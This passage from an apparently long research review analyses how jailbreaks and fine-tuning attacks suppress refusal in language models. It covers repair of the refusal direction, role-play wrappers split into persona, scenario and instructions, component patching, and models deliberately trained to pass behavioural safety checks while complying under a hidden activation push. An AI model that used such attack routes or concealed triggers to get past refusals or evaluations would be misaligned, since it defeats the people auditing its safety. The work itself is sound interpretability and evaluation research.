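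Kabir and Tiganj then tried to repair the altered models. They ran the original and altered models on the same harmful prompt and moved the altered model's hidden state $h$ towards the original's, along the refusal direction only:

$$h_{\text{repaired}} = h + \lambda\,(a_0 - a)\,\hat{r}$$

Here $a_0$ and $a$ are the projections in the original and altered models, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the repair. Setting $\lambda = 1$ restores the original projection exactly. In both model families, the repair worked well after direction removal, partly after reinforcement learning and hardly at all after fine-tuning. The researchers also tested random directions to check that the recovery was specific to the refusal direction.

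The repair's success after direction removal would be expected if losing the component caused the compliance. Its partial success after reinforcement learning suggests that the loss contributes but that something else also changed. However, Kabir and Tiganj tried several layers and strengths, including values of $\lambda$ above 1, and compared the best results. A repair that needs $\lambda$ above 1 pushes the model past its normal state, so it could compensate for a change elsewhere.

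The repair's failure after fine-tuning is the hardest result to interpret. The cause of compliance may lie outside the refusal direction. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have rotated that direction, so that later layers no longer respond in the same way when the projection onto the old direction is restored. Broad damage to the model could also make the repair fail. Repeating the repair with a direction extracted from the fine-tuned model would help distinguish these explanations.

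### Fine-tuning is not one mechanism either

Two models can also differ internally when both have been fine-tuned. *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared two fine-tuning attacks on Llama 2 7B Chat. One trained the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The other, called identity shifting, trained the model to adopt a new identity and introduce itself accordingly. Both raised average harmfulness from nearly 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale, and the researchers selected the versions of the two models with the most similar scores. This matches outcomes more deliberately than training each model to the maximum score, although two models may still need different amounts of training to reach the same score.

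Leong and colleagues divided refusal into three stages: recognising a harmful instruction, starting to refuse, and completing the refusal. To test recognition, they built probes from the original model's hidden states at the last token of the prompt and applied them to both altered models. The probes worked almost as well on the identity-shifted model as on the original. On the model trained on harmful examples, they worked well in the middle layers but much less well beyond layer 19.

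The attacks also affected the answer's first word differently. Training on harmful examples lowered the model's scores for typical refusal openings, such as "Sorry", by an average of 7.0, while identity shifting lowered them by 3.9. Both attacks raised the scores for compliant openings by about 4. To test the completion stage, the researchers forced the answer to begin with part of a refusal. With up to 50 tokens of a refusal in place, both models still produced unsafe text about half as often as they did without it. Identity shifting generally did more damage at this stage.

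Training on harmful examples affected the probe readings and opening words more, while identity shifting affected the completion of refusals more. A difference of degree could explain the stronger suppression of refusal openings, but the full pattern is harder to explain that way. "Fine-tuning" is therefore too broad to have a single mechanism, and Kabir and Tiganj's results may not hold for fine-tuning on other kinds of examples.

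The evidence about recognition is weaker than the labels suggest. Because the probes came from the original model, they could fail on an altered one if the harm signal had only changed direction. They also read the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues later found that the later layers of the same model track refusal more than harm. Training on harmful examples may therefore have weakened the refusal signal while leaving recognition intact. The probes stayed accurate in layers 14 to 16 after both attacks, which is consistent with this explanation. Leong and colleagues used patching to trace how information about harmful words reaches the end of the prompt, but did not test whether restoring the weakened signal would make the altered model refuse again.

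## When a difference in hidden states implies a difference in mechanism

Several of the studies above infer a difference in mechanism from a difference in hidden states. Psychologists have long disputed the same inference in brain imaging. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen as a rough measure of activity in each part of the brain. Psychologists disagree about whether different patterns of activity during two tasks show that the mind performs the tasks in different ways.

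### The case for the inference

The neuroscientist Richard Henson defended a version of this conclusion in *What can functional neuroimaging tell the experimental psychologist?* (2005). He argued that if activity under two conditions differs qualitatively, the conditions must differ in at least one mental function, provided that functions map systematically onto brain structures. In *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging* (2006), he needed only a weak form of that assumption, namely that within one experiment, the same process does not use different brain regions in different conditions.

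The argument extends one from the study of brain damage. In the nineteenth century, Paul Broca described patients who could barely speak but still understood speech, and Carl Wernicke described patients who spoke fluently but understood little. This pattern, called a double dissociation, suggests that speaking and understanding depend on at least partly separate processes. Henson applied the same logic to activity in two brain regions instead of scores on two tests.

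He set several requirements for calling a difference qualitative. The minimum is a statistical interaction, meaning that switching conditions affects the two regions differently. It isn't enough for region 1 to pass a significance threshold under one condition and region 2 under the other, since a region that misses the threshold may still be active. But a single process could produce an interaction by raising activity in one region and lowering it in the other. To rule this out, both regions must also respond in the same direction, relative to a baseline, under at least one condition. The safest evidence is a crossover, in which each region is more active under a different condition, because blood flow may respond more strongly to neural activity in one region than in another.

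Henson illustrated this with an experiment on memory. People studied a list of words and later said whether they remembered seeing each word or just knew that they had. The posterior cingulate was more active for "remember", a region of the right frontal cortex was more active for "know", and both regions were less active for new words. This seemed to favour theories with two kinds of memory over those with a single scale of memory strength. A second experiment then found that the frontal region responded most when people were unsure, whether or not the word was new, so its activity probably reflected extra checking before a decision rather than a separate kind of memory.

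### Two readings and one hidden variable

In a related test, the psychologist Saul Sternberg (1999) looked for selective influence, in which one manipulation changes part A of a process but not part B, and another changes B but not A. Henson (2011) replied to Sternberg's later article, *Modular processes in mind and brain* (2011), with *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, in which he asks what anyone can infer when measurements distort the underlying process in unknown ways.

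Henson assumes only that each measurement is monotonic, so that it never changes direction as the underlying quantity rises. If a single variable $c$ lies behind two measurements, then

$$M_1 = f_1(c) \qquad\qquad M_2 = f_2(c)$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are monotonic. Suppose one change of conditions raises both measurements, and another raises one but lowers the other. No single $c$ can produce this pattern, which psychologists call a reversed association. With only one measurement, such as a refusal rate, even a crossover between two experimental factors is compatible with a single process.

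The worked model shows how this would apply to jailbreaks. Here are its harm and refusal signals, including those for a second version of route B that cuts the gain to 0.125.

| | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, no attack | 4 | 4 |
| Route A | 1 | 1 |
| Route B | 4 | 1 |
| Stronger route B | 4 | 0.5 |

The harm and refusal signals both rise from the harmless request to the harmful one. From route A to the stronger route B, the harm signal rises but the refusal signal falls. Together, these two comparisons form a reversed association. The persona and rewriting attacks that Chua and colleagues measured on Llama-3.1-8B show the same kind of pattern.

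The original route B doesn't pass the test. A monotonic measurement may have flat stretches, so a single variable could account for both signals. As that variable rises from the harmless request through route A and route B to the unattacked harmful request, the harm signals would be 0, 1, 4 and 4, and the refusal signals 0, 1, 1 and 4. The two routes are distinct by construction, but their refusal signals are equal, so no reversal can occur. Comparing attacks with equal refusal rates is therefore not always the best way to find a difference in mechanism, and varying the strength of the attacks may reveal more.

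A test of selective influence would also fail to detect the difference. In the worked model the harm signal feeds into the refusal signal, so no attack can weaken the harm signal without weakening the refusal signal, unless it also raises the gain. The absence of a reversed association or a double dissociation is not evidence for a single process, although finding either can be good evidence for two.

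### Page's objection

*What can't functional neuroimaging tell the cognitive psychologist?* (Page, 2006) objects that most psychological theories describe how the mind works and make no necessary predictions about where brain activity should occur. If neither of two theories predicts a pattern of activity, finding that pattern cannot favour one over the other. Page also pointed out that any two stimuli a person can tell apart must produce some difference in the brain, so a sensitive enough scanner would find a new "function" for every such pair.

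Page's main example is the map of sound frequencies in the auditory cortex, where high and low tones activate different places. By Henson's rule, hearing a high tone and hearing a low one would involve different functions, although both are frequency detection. Page also warned about activity that is only a by-product. The word "run" may activate areas involved in movement and "rough" may activate areas involved in touch, but nobody would conclude that people look up the two words by different processes.

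Henson (2006) argued that no single experiment refutes a psychological theory, and that theories compete to explain a growing body of evidence. He thought imaging could add to that evidence if researchers accepted some linking assumptions, as they already do when they study brain damage. Henson later answered that whether two places on the frequency map differ in function depends on the level of description. They detect different frequencies, but the map as a whole has one function. He also expected researchers to follow up any difference they found. If pictures of Chinese and Japanese food produced different activity, they would next check whether colour or shape explained it, for instance by using written names instead.

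Page's first objection is weaker for jailbreaks, because a hypothesis can be about hidden states from the start. For example, "role-play weakens the harm signal" predicts what a researcher should find in the hidden states. Page's point about by-products is harder to answer. Henson's conclusion that at least one function differs could hold for a role-play prompt and a code prompt simply because the model processes fiction in one and code in the other, whether or not that affects refusal.

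### Which assumptions carry over

A language model is in one respect a better subject than a brain. Henson warned that a reversed association shows only that the two processes occur somewhere at or before the points of measurement, and that in a system with feedback they could occur anywhere. A model reading a prompt has no such feedback, and researchers can record every hidden state directly instead of inferring activity from blood flow.

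The assumption that one process always uses the same structures is less secure, because a model may represent the same property along different directions at different positions, as Qwen2.5-7B appears to do with harmfulness. The monotonic assumption can also fail. If a reading reflects both harm and format, a code prompt might lower the reading even though the harm signal has risen.

The choice of what to measure is a bigger problem. A brain region has a location that exists independently of the experiment, but a direction in hidden-state space can be whatever the researcher chooses. Let $m_1$ to $m_4$ be the average hidden states for harmless requests, plain harmful requests, attack A and attack B. A direction $w$ that gives any four readings $c_1$ to $c_4$ has to satisfy

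$$w^\top m_i = c_i \qquad i = 1, 2, 3, 4$$

With 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama-3.1-8B, this is four equations in 4,096 unknowns. The equations have solutions whenever the four averages are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, which is almost always true in practice. A researcher who searches for two directions that show a reversed association will therefore almost certainly find them. Testing on new prompts might not expose the problem, because the averages really do differ. The pattern is informative only if the researcher chose the directions for another reason, such as their effect on the model's answers, before looking at how the attacks differ.

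### A large difference that does nothing

Whether a difference in hidden states matters for refusal depends on its direction as well as its size. Let $\delta$ be the difference between two attacks' average hidden states at one layer and token, and let $u$ be a vector of length one along the direction that affects refusal there. The difference splits into two parts:

$$\delta = (u^\top \delta)\,u + \delta_\perp$$

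The first part lies along $u$ and can change the refusal rate. The second part, $\delta_\perp$, is orthogonal to $u$, so it has no effect on refusal if $u$ is the only direction that does.

Suppose $\delta$ has length 10, its part along $u$ is only 0.1, and hidden states vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The idle part then has length $\sqrt{100 - 0.01}$, which is almost exactly 10. If a linear probe puts its threshold halfway between the two averages, the threshold is 5 standard deviations from each. The probe then classifies a share $\Phi(5)$ of prompts correctly, which is about three errors in ten million.

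The effect on refusal is tiny by comparison. If the first attack leaves $r - t$ at −1, as in the worked model, and the second leaves it at −0.9, the refusal rates are

$$\Phi(-1) = 15.9\% \qquad\qquad \Phi(-0.9) = 18.4\%$$

Detecting that gap with 80% power at the 5% level would take about 3,450 prompts per attack. A probe given only the projection onto $u$ would be right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. The nearly perfect probe is accurate because of differences that don't affect the answer.

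The relevant part could plausibly be this small. If a difference of length 10 pointed in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, its typical component along any given direction would be $10/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.16. Real differences between attacks are not random, and an attack that works by lowering the refusal signal must move the hidden state along $u$ relative to the plain request. But two attacks could move it along $u$ by the same amount and differ from each other only in ways that don't affect refusal.

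A large difference along $u$ would not establish distinct mechanisms either, since it is only a difference of degree. A researcher would need to compare at least two causally relevant variables, such as a harm signal and a refusal signal.

The split also depends on knowing every direction that affects refusal, and there may be more than one. Later layers might turn a difference that seems to have no effect into one that affects refusal. To find out whether $\delta_\perp$ has an effect, a researcher has to change it and see whether the model's answers change.

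### Controlling for the prompts

The objection that "the prompts were different" is too vague to be useful. Henson argued that a possible confound is worth considering only if it relates to an existing theory and experimenters can vary it separately from the process they want to study. At least six features of jailbreak experiments arguably meet that standard.

Format is the most obvious, and the best control for it is to put harmless requests into the same attack formats. Let $\bar h$ be the average hidden state for each combination of attack and request. The comparison is then

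$$D = \big[\bar h_{A,\,\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{A,\,\text{harmless}}\big] - \big[\bar h_{B,\,\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{B,\,\text{harmless}}\big]$$

Suppose the value along some direction is 7 for harmful requests and 6 for harmless ones in a persona format, and 1 and 0 in a code format. The attacks differ by 6 on harmful requests, but $D$ is 0, so the whole difference comes from the format. $D$ removes the effect of format completely only if the format adds the same amount to every request. A format that changes how the model interprets the request still contributes to $D$.

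Persona prompts also tend to be much longer than plain requests. Researchers can control for length by adding neutral text to the shorter prompts or by comparing prompts of similar length. They can also check how well length alone separates the groups. If it does nearly as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the groups differ in anything besides length.

The last token of the request varies between attacks, which makes hidden states read there hard to compare. Researchers can avoid this by reading the template markers instead, but the last marker mostly reflects refusal, so those studying harm recognition may still need to read the request's own tokens. They could then use attacks that leave the final words of the request unchanged.

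Differences in topic can outweigh other differences between hidden states. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, compared which internal features were active in Llama 2 7B Chat for a harmless prompt and for an attack. They scored the difference from 0 (all features matched) to 1 (none matched). In their main set of 30 pairs, many of which had related topics, the average was 0.37. In 500 further pairs with unrelated topics, such as polar bears and hacking, every score was between 0.87 and 0.98. Using the same requests under every attack controls for topic. If researchers train a probe, they should keep all versions of a request together in either the training set or the test set, so that the probe can't succeed by recognising the topic.

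Some attacks use text that a model rarely sees, such as meaningless strings or unusual encodings, and a probe may detect only that the text is strange. Equally strange text that doesn't work as an attack is a good control. Arditi and colleagues used random strings this way when they tested an optimised suffix.

Studying only successful attempts creates a less obvious problem. Suppose an attack does nothing at all in the worked model, so the refusal signal still averages 4, and suppose the noise consists of variation between requests that is visible in the hidden states. The model still answers 2.3% of the requests, namely those whose refusal signal happens to fall below the threshold of 2. The average signal for those requests is

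$$4 - \frac{\phi(2)}{\Phi(-2)} \approx 1.6$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard normal curve. Someone who looked only at the successes would conclude that the attack had lowered the refusal signal from 4 to 1.6. Recording failures as well would correct this. So would a comparison with harmful requests that the model answers without any attack, which Zhao and colleagues included in their results.

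### Control tasks for probes

Another check, the control task, tests the probe itself. Researchers introduced it in 2019 while training probes to find grammatical information in language models. They assigned an arbitrary label to each word in the vocabulary, so that "cat" might always belong to class 3, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels had no meaning, the probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. If it did almost as well on these labels as on real parts of speech, its success on parts of speech was poor evidence that the model represented grammar in a readily usable form.

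Attack templates recur in jailbreak studies as words did in those experiments. A matching control task would give each template an arbitrary label, train a probe on some requests and test it on other requests in the same templates. High accuracy would mean that the probe can memorise templates. Its accuracy at predicting jailbreak success would then need to be clearly higher than it could achieve by memorising each template's success rate. This control would usefully supplement tests such as Kirch and colleagues'.

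More recent results show the limits of such checks. Guo and colleagues' hidden-state measurements passed a check that used randomly reassigned category labels, but success and refusal rates alone identified the categories about as well. A control task also can't show that a model uses the information a probe finds.

### Detecting an attack and explaining it

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, trained simple classifiers to distinguish jailbreak prompts from benign ones using the hidden states of eight models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each layer, they compressed each prompt's hidden states into 20 numbers, which they gave to a classifier. The classifiers separated the two groups well in every model, and the separation appeared in early layers.

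They explicitly decline to treat this as evidence that any layer causes jailbreaks, and their choice of models supports that caution. Three of the eight were base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or refuse. Another was a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose refusal behaviour had been removed. If jailbreak prompts produce a recognisable pattern in the hidden states of models with little or no refusal to disable, that pattern cannot be specific to how a jailbreak defeats refusal. It probably reflects the prompts' wording and structure, at least in part. The pattern can still be useful for a detector, which only has to recognise attacks.

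Kadali and Papalexakis then used the classifiers to intervene on the model that lacked refusals. Whenever a classifier was fairly confident that a layer's output came from a jailbreak prompt, they skipped that layer. By their count, this stopped 78 of 100 jailbreak prompts and left the answers to 94 of 100 benign prompts intact. Skipping only the attention part of those layers stopped 61 of the jailbreak prompts.

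Those numbers are weaker evidence about mechanism than they seem. For jailbreak prompts, a truncated, repetitive or incoherent answer counted as a successful defence, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 78 were like this. Skipping layers may simply have broken the model's ability to answer. The results on benign prompts don't rule this out, because the system skipped a layer only when the classifier flagged it, which presumably happened much less often for those prompts. Skipping the same layers on benign prompts, or the same number of randomly chosen layers on jailbreak prompts, would help show whether the effect was specific. The paper also gives no success rate for the 100 jailbreak prompts without the intervention, so some might have failed anyway.

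### What thirty prompts can support

To get closer to an explanation, Wagle and colleagues built attribution graphs, in which each node is an internal feature of the model and each link is an estimate of how strongly one feature affects another. For each of their 30 pairs, they compared the graph for a harmless prompt with the graph for an attack. Four of the 30 attacks succeeded.

Wagle and colleagues tested four measures of the difference between the graphs, and only path rerouting was significantly correlated with jailbreak success (correlation 0.461, p = 0.010). Path rerouting is the average relative change in the strength of the 20 strongest paths through the harmless prompt's graph. They conclude that successful jailbreaks send computation along different pathways and don't just switch off safety features.

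Testing four measures makes a chance result more likely, but not by enough to dismiss this one. If none of the measures were related to success and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.010 or lower would be about 4%. The small number of successes is a more serious concern. Because the outcome is yes-or-no, the correlation amounts to comparing two averages, 1.18 for the four successes and 0.56 for the 26 failures.

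A single doubtful case could change the conclusion. In the successful jailbreak with the most rerouting, the model began "As a responsible and ethical AI language", which often opens a refusal, but the researchers report that it went on to give technical content. Their published figures imply that counting this answer as a refusal would have lowered the correlation to about 0.32, with a p-value of about 0.09.

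Even if every outcome is correct, the correlation may be an overestimate. With 30 pairs, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be significant at the 5% level, so a weaker true correlation would be significant only if the study overestimated it.

The result also didn't hold up when Wagle and colleagues extended the graphs from the first six layers to the first 16, using the same 30 pairs. The correlation fell to 0.213 (p = 0.258), and the new rerouting scores were practically unrelated to the old ones. They attribute this to poor features in some of the added layers, which they had approximated with small auxiliary networks. But their published figures show the same problem in the original six layers, where the approximation captured only 21% of the variation in one layer and 44% in another.

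The run with 500 additional pairs could not test whether rerouting correlates with success. Because the topics were unrelated, the two graphs shared almost no paths, and the rerouting score was exactly zero for every pair. In the original set, rerouting correlated much more strongly with success among the ten attacks that moved from a harmless topic to a harmful one (0.865). A cut-off of 0.8 perfectly separated successes from failures for those ten and one similar attack, but the researchers chose it after seeing the results and acknowledge that the pattern needs replication.

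Finally, the researchers tried to test causation directly. In each of the four successful attacks, they switched off the three features whose activity had increased most, but the model never went back to refusing. They suggest that removing three features is not enough because the attacks spread their effects over many. That may be so, but I would expect the same result if those features were by-products of the attack. The researchers chose the features by how much their activity increased, not by how much they affected the answer, and did not restore the original paths. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether rerouting helps an attack succeed or only accompanies it.

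## Interventions that tell attack routes apart

### Restoring one variable at a time

Setting one variable back to its normal value and checking whether the model refuses again is a better test than switching off whatever increased during an attack. In the worked model, a harmful request normally has harm signal $s = 4$, gain $g = 1$, refusal signal $r = 4$ and threshold $t = 2$. Each attack route lowers the refusal rate from 97.7% to 15.9%. The table shows the refusal rate after each intervention.

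| Intervention | Route A: weaker harm signal | Route B: lower gain | Route C: higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Restore $s$ to 4 | 97.7% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Restore $g$ to 1 | 15.9% | 97.7% | 15.9% |
| Restore $r$ to 4 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 15.9% |
| Restore $t$ to 2 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 97.7% |
| Add 3 to $r$ | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

Restoring the harm signal undoes the effect of route A but not route B, while restoring the gain does the reverse. This shows that the two routes change different variables. Restoring the refusal signal cannot tell them apart, because both routes lower it.

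Adding 3 to the refusal signal repairs all three routes, so the ability of a steering vector like Ball and colleagues' to stop many kinds of attack doesn't show that they share a mechanism. Adding a fixed amount further upstream can also mislead. Only route A changed the harm signal, but adding 3 to that signal repairs routes A and C and raises refusal under route B to 40.1%.

Harmless requests can help distinguish restoration from addition. In the worked model, they have a harm signal of 0, and the model refuses 2.3% of them. Restoring whichever variable the attack changed leaves that rate at 2.3%. Adding 3 to the refusal signal $r$ raises the rate to 84.1% under routes A and B. Under route C, the rate stays at 2.3% because the addition exactly cancels the increase in the threshold $t$, so refusal counts cannot distinguish adding 3 to $r$ from restoring $t$.

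An attack may also change two variables at once. If it lowers $s$ to 1 and raises $t$ to 5, the model almost never refuses. Restoring either variable alone raises the refusal rate to only 15.9%, but restoring both returns it to 97.7%. If restoring one variable has little effect, the researcher may therefore have found only part of the cause.

### What a role-play changes inside the model

In real models, researchers restore directions or the outputs of components. Chowdhury, Chang and Li do this in detail for one family of attacks in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, and wrote a benign counterpart to each that kept its topic, grammar and requested format. They placed both versions in four role-play wrappers, each of which gives the model a professional role, sets the request in a scenario and ends with instructions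 for the answer.

Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain harmful requests, depending on the model and the set of requests. Under role-play, the refusal rate averaged over the four wrappers fell to between 0% and 10.4%. The researchers divided the requests that a model had refused in plain form into reversed refusals, which it no longer refused under role-play, and retained refusals, which it still refused.

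For each group they subtracted the average hidden state for the benign requests from the average for the harmful ones. Let $\Delta$ be this contrast without the role-play and $\Delta'$ the same contrast with it. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their two measures are

$$\text{HR} = \frac{\Delta'_{\text{req}} \cdot \Delta_{\text{req}}}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{req}} \rVert^2} \qquad\qquad \text{RT} = \frac{\Delta'_{\text{start}} \cdot \Delta_{\text{start}}}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{start}} \rVert^2}$$

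Harmfulness retention (HR) uses the tokens of the request, and refusal transfer (RT) uses the template markers that open the assistant's turn. A value of 1 means the contrast is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains along that direction. The benign requests have the same wrapper as the harmful ones, which helps control for format. The table gives the results on AdvBench, averaged over the last quarter of the layers.

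| Model | HR, reversed | RT, reversed | HR, retained | RT, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | 0.07 | none | none |

HR is about the same whether or not the model still refuses, but RT is two to three times as high when the model still refuses as when it doesn't. Qwen3-14B had no retained refusals to compare. The pattern was the same on HarmBench, although RT was higher in both groups. The difference in RT remained when both groups used the same reference direction.

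Rotation of the signal explains only part of the drop in RT. In Llama, the contrast at the start of the answer shrank to 29% of its original length, and its cosine similarity with the original direction was 0.47.

High HR and low RT fit route B, in which the harm signal survives but has less effect on refusal. However, the architecture guarantees part of the high HR, because instructions placed after the request cannot change the request's hidden states. Most of the plain prompts also came with a short system message that the role-play prompts lacked, which could contribute to this pattern. Gemma showed the same pattern with no system message in either condition, so the missing message is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

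### Adding back what the role-play removed

The researchers next added $\alpha(\Delta_{\text{start}} - \Delta'_{\text{start}})$ to the hidden states at the start of the answer, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In Llama, this brought the refusal rate to 100% under every wrapper. They also subtracted $\alpha$ times the projection onto $\Delta_{\text{start}}$ from the hidden states of plain harmful requests, which eliminated up to 96.8% of the refusals in a group.

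Both results show that hidden states at this point influence refusal, but the most effective edits went beyond simple restoration or removal. The most effective repairs used strengths of 1.5 to 3, so they added more than the role-play had taken away on average. A strength of 1 is enough to remove the projection, but the most effective removals used strengths of 2 to 3, which reverse its sign. For example, a strength of 2 turns a projection of 5 into −5. The researchers tested these edits on the same requests they had used to compute the directions, and they describe the results as exploratory.

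The repair is an addition, so by itself it could succeed under any of the three routes. It also did not always work. On AdvBench, the best repair of Qwen3-14B raised refusal by 99.2 percentage points under one wrapper and 0.2 points under another.

### Eight versions of a wrapper

Chowdhury and colleagues then split each wrapper into a persona, a scenario and the closing instructions, and tested all eight combinations. The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B over both sets of requests.

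| Parts present | Refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% |
| Instructions | 64.6% | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% |
| Persona and instructions | 40.3% | 50.9% |
| Scenario and instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% |

No part has much effect alone, but together they raise harmful compliance by 66 points. In the table, combining persona with scenario leaves practically the same refusal rate as combining scenario with instructions, but their rates of harmful compliance differ by 15 points.

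A threshold can produce a similar pattern even if the parts don't interact inside the model. Suppose each part lowers $r - t$ by 1 in the worked model. The refusal rate falls from 97.7% to 84.1% with one part, 50% with two and 15.9% with three. The first part lowers the refusal rate by 14 points and the second by 34, although both have the same effect on $r - t$.

Such a threshold probably doesn't explain the whole result. Converting the average refusal rates to values of $r - t$ and adding the separate effects predicts about 48% refusal for scenario with instructions, but the observed rate is 23.7%. This comparison is rough because the rates are averages over different models and requests. In the version of this experiment that included Qwen3-14B, an automatic judge also marked 9,302 of 58,496 responses as uncertain, and the researchers calculate that reclassifying these responses could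 reverse the sign of the interaction.

### Replacing the outputs of particular components

The most specific tests used only Llama-3.1-8B and one wrapper with its persona removed. The researchers ran the model on a prompt that included both the scenario and the instructions. At the start of the answer, they replaced the outputs of selected components with the outputs from the same request without either the scenario or the instructions.

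The three attention heads selected for the scenario were all in layer 15 (counting from 0). Replacing their outputs on 258 held-out requests lowered harmful compliance by 56.2 points (95% confidence interval 49.6 to 62.6) and raised refusal by 62.8 points. Replacing the outputs of two random groups of three heads from the same layer raised harmful compliance by 0.4 and 16.3 points. A third random group lowered it by 37.2 points, but that group included one of the selected heads.

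For the instructions, replacing the output of a feed-forward module (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) in layer 10 lowered harmful compliance by 33.3 points, and replacing three heads in layer 12 lowered it by 29.5 points.

Transfers in the other direction had smaller effects. Putting the layer 15 heads' scenario outputs into a prompt without the scenario raised harmful compliance by 20.5 points, and doing the same with the layer 12 heads raised it by only 1.2. Replacing these heads' outputs is therefore enough to undo much of the attack's effect but not to reproduce it.

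The held-out results are not fully independent, because 230 of the 258 requests had appeared in earlier analyses that could have influenced the choice of components. Still, the researchers fixed the components before this test, and the three-head result was almost the same on a separate set of 128 requests (55.5 points).

The early screening results include a test close to the crossed test in the worked model. The table shows the percentage-point change in harmful compliance on 128 development requests.

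| Component replaced | With outputs from the prompt without the scenario | With outputs from the prompt without the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| All attention heads, layer 15 | −35.9 | +23.4 |
| Feed-forward module, layer 10 | −5.5 | −33.6 |

Removing the scenario's influence works mainly in the first component, and removing the instructions' influence works mainly in the second. This is fairly good evidence that two parts of a single jailbreak act partly through different components. "Role-play", like "fine-tuning", may therefore be too broad to have one mechanism. But the researchers chose these components partly for their effects on these requests, and the held-out tests reproduced only the two large reductions. Both components could also feed into the same refusal signal later in the model.

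Finding an influential component does not reveal what it computes. The researchers suspected that the layer 15 heads distinguish instructions to carry out an activity from instructions to analyse it. Transferring the heads' outputs from prompts with carry-out instructions to prompts with analysis instructions lowered harmful compliance by 43.8 to 59.4 points. However, transfers between different wordings of the analysis instruction changed it by −12.5 and +25.0 points, so the heads also respond to wording. The researchers do not claim to have identified the heads' function or shown that they act through the contrast that RT measures.

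All of this concerns role-play, including the automatically generated prompts the study tried. To compare role-play with an optimised suffix, for example, someone would have to find the components that carry the suffix's effect and then restore each attack's components under both attacks. If each restoration worked only against its own attack, that would be the crossed result that separates routes A and B.

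### Models that match until someone pushes them

Interventions can also reveal differences that other measurements miss. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B to refuse harmful requests in ordinary use but comply when a small fixed vector is added to each model's hidden states at one middle layer.

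On plainly worded harmful requests, the altered copies complied no more often than the originals. A probe trained on each original model had an AUROC of about 1.0 on both that model and its copy. The researchers then searched for a small change to the hidden states at the chosen layer that would make the model comply, without giving the search the vector used in training.

| Model | Original: compliance after the search | Altered copy: compliance after the search |
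|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 48% | 82% |

Random perturbations of the same size produced compliance on at most 12% of prompts, so the copies were not simply fragile. The contrast is weakest for Qwen, whose original model already complied about half the time.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that probes on undisturbed hidden states cannot certify that a model is robust. However, their probe used hidden states averaged over the tokens of a response to distinguish refusals from compliant answers that the researchers supplied. This task was rather easy, because the words of the response alone would almost always be enough to tell the two apart.

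A different measurement did distinguish the models. At the last prompt token, the altered copies' middle-layer hidden states were close to those of an openly harmful model. But an auditor would have had to train a harmful version first to find the direction used in that comparison.

The experiment shows that two models can have equal refusal rates and equal probe scores but still differ internally. The difference could be in their safety margins rather than in the mechanisms by which they refuse. Suppose two models use the same mechanism, but $r - t$ is 6 in one and 3 in the other. Both refuse almost every harmful request. A push that lowers $r - t$ by 4 leaves the first refusing 97.7% of the time and the second only 15.9%.

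Two further results suggest that the altered models differ from the originals by more than a smaller margin. Pushing hidden states along the harmful direction by 6% of their typical length raised the altered Gemma model's compliance from 0 to 96% at the chosen layer, but had no such effect at any other layer tested. The researchers also copied the altered models' hidden states at that layer into the originals. The originals then complied with 17% (Gemma), 55% (Llama) and 43% (Qwen) of requests, compared with 0%, 2% and 13% when they received their own hidden states. At least part of the difference is therefore in the hidden states rather than in how later layers process them.

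Jiang and colleagues built these models deliberately and present them as proof that such a case can exist. They also tested four released safety-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no large weakness of this kind. The clearest sign was in Qwen2.5-7B, which complied on 16 of 60 prompts after a push along the harmful direction and on 8 of 60 after a push along a random direction.

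### Searching for the smallest repair

Both studies used interventions chosen in advance or from a limited list. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) presents LOCA, a method that searches for the smallest set of internal changes that makes one particular jailbreak prompt fail. Each explanation applies only to that prompt. LOCA uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states down into many directions, called features, which people can often interpret from the texts that activate them.

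LOCA compares the jailbreak with the plain version of the same request, which the model refuses. It pairs each token of the jailbreak with a token of the plain request, stretching or shortening the plain request to fit. For every token $i$ and feature direction $v$ at one layer, it then estimates how much setting that feature to its value in the plain request would help:

$$d(i, v) = \big[\nabla_{h_i} \text{KL}(p_o \,\|\, p_j) \cdot v\big] \times \big[(h_o - h_i) \cdot v\big]$$

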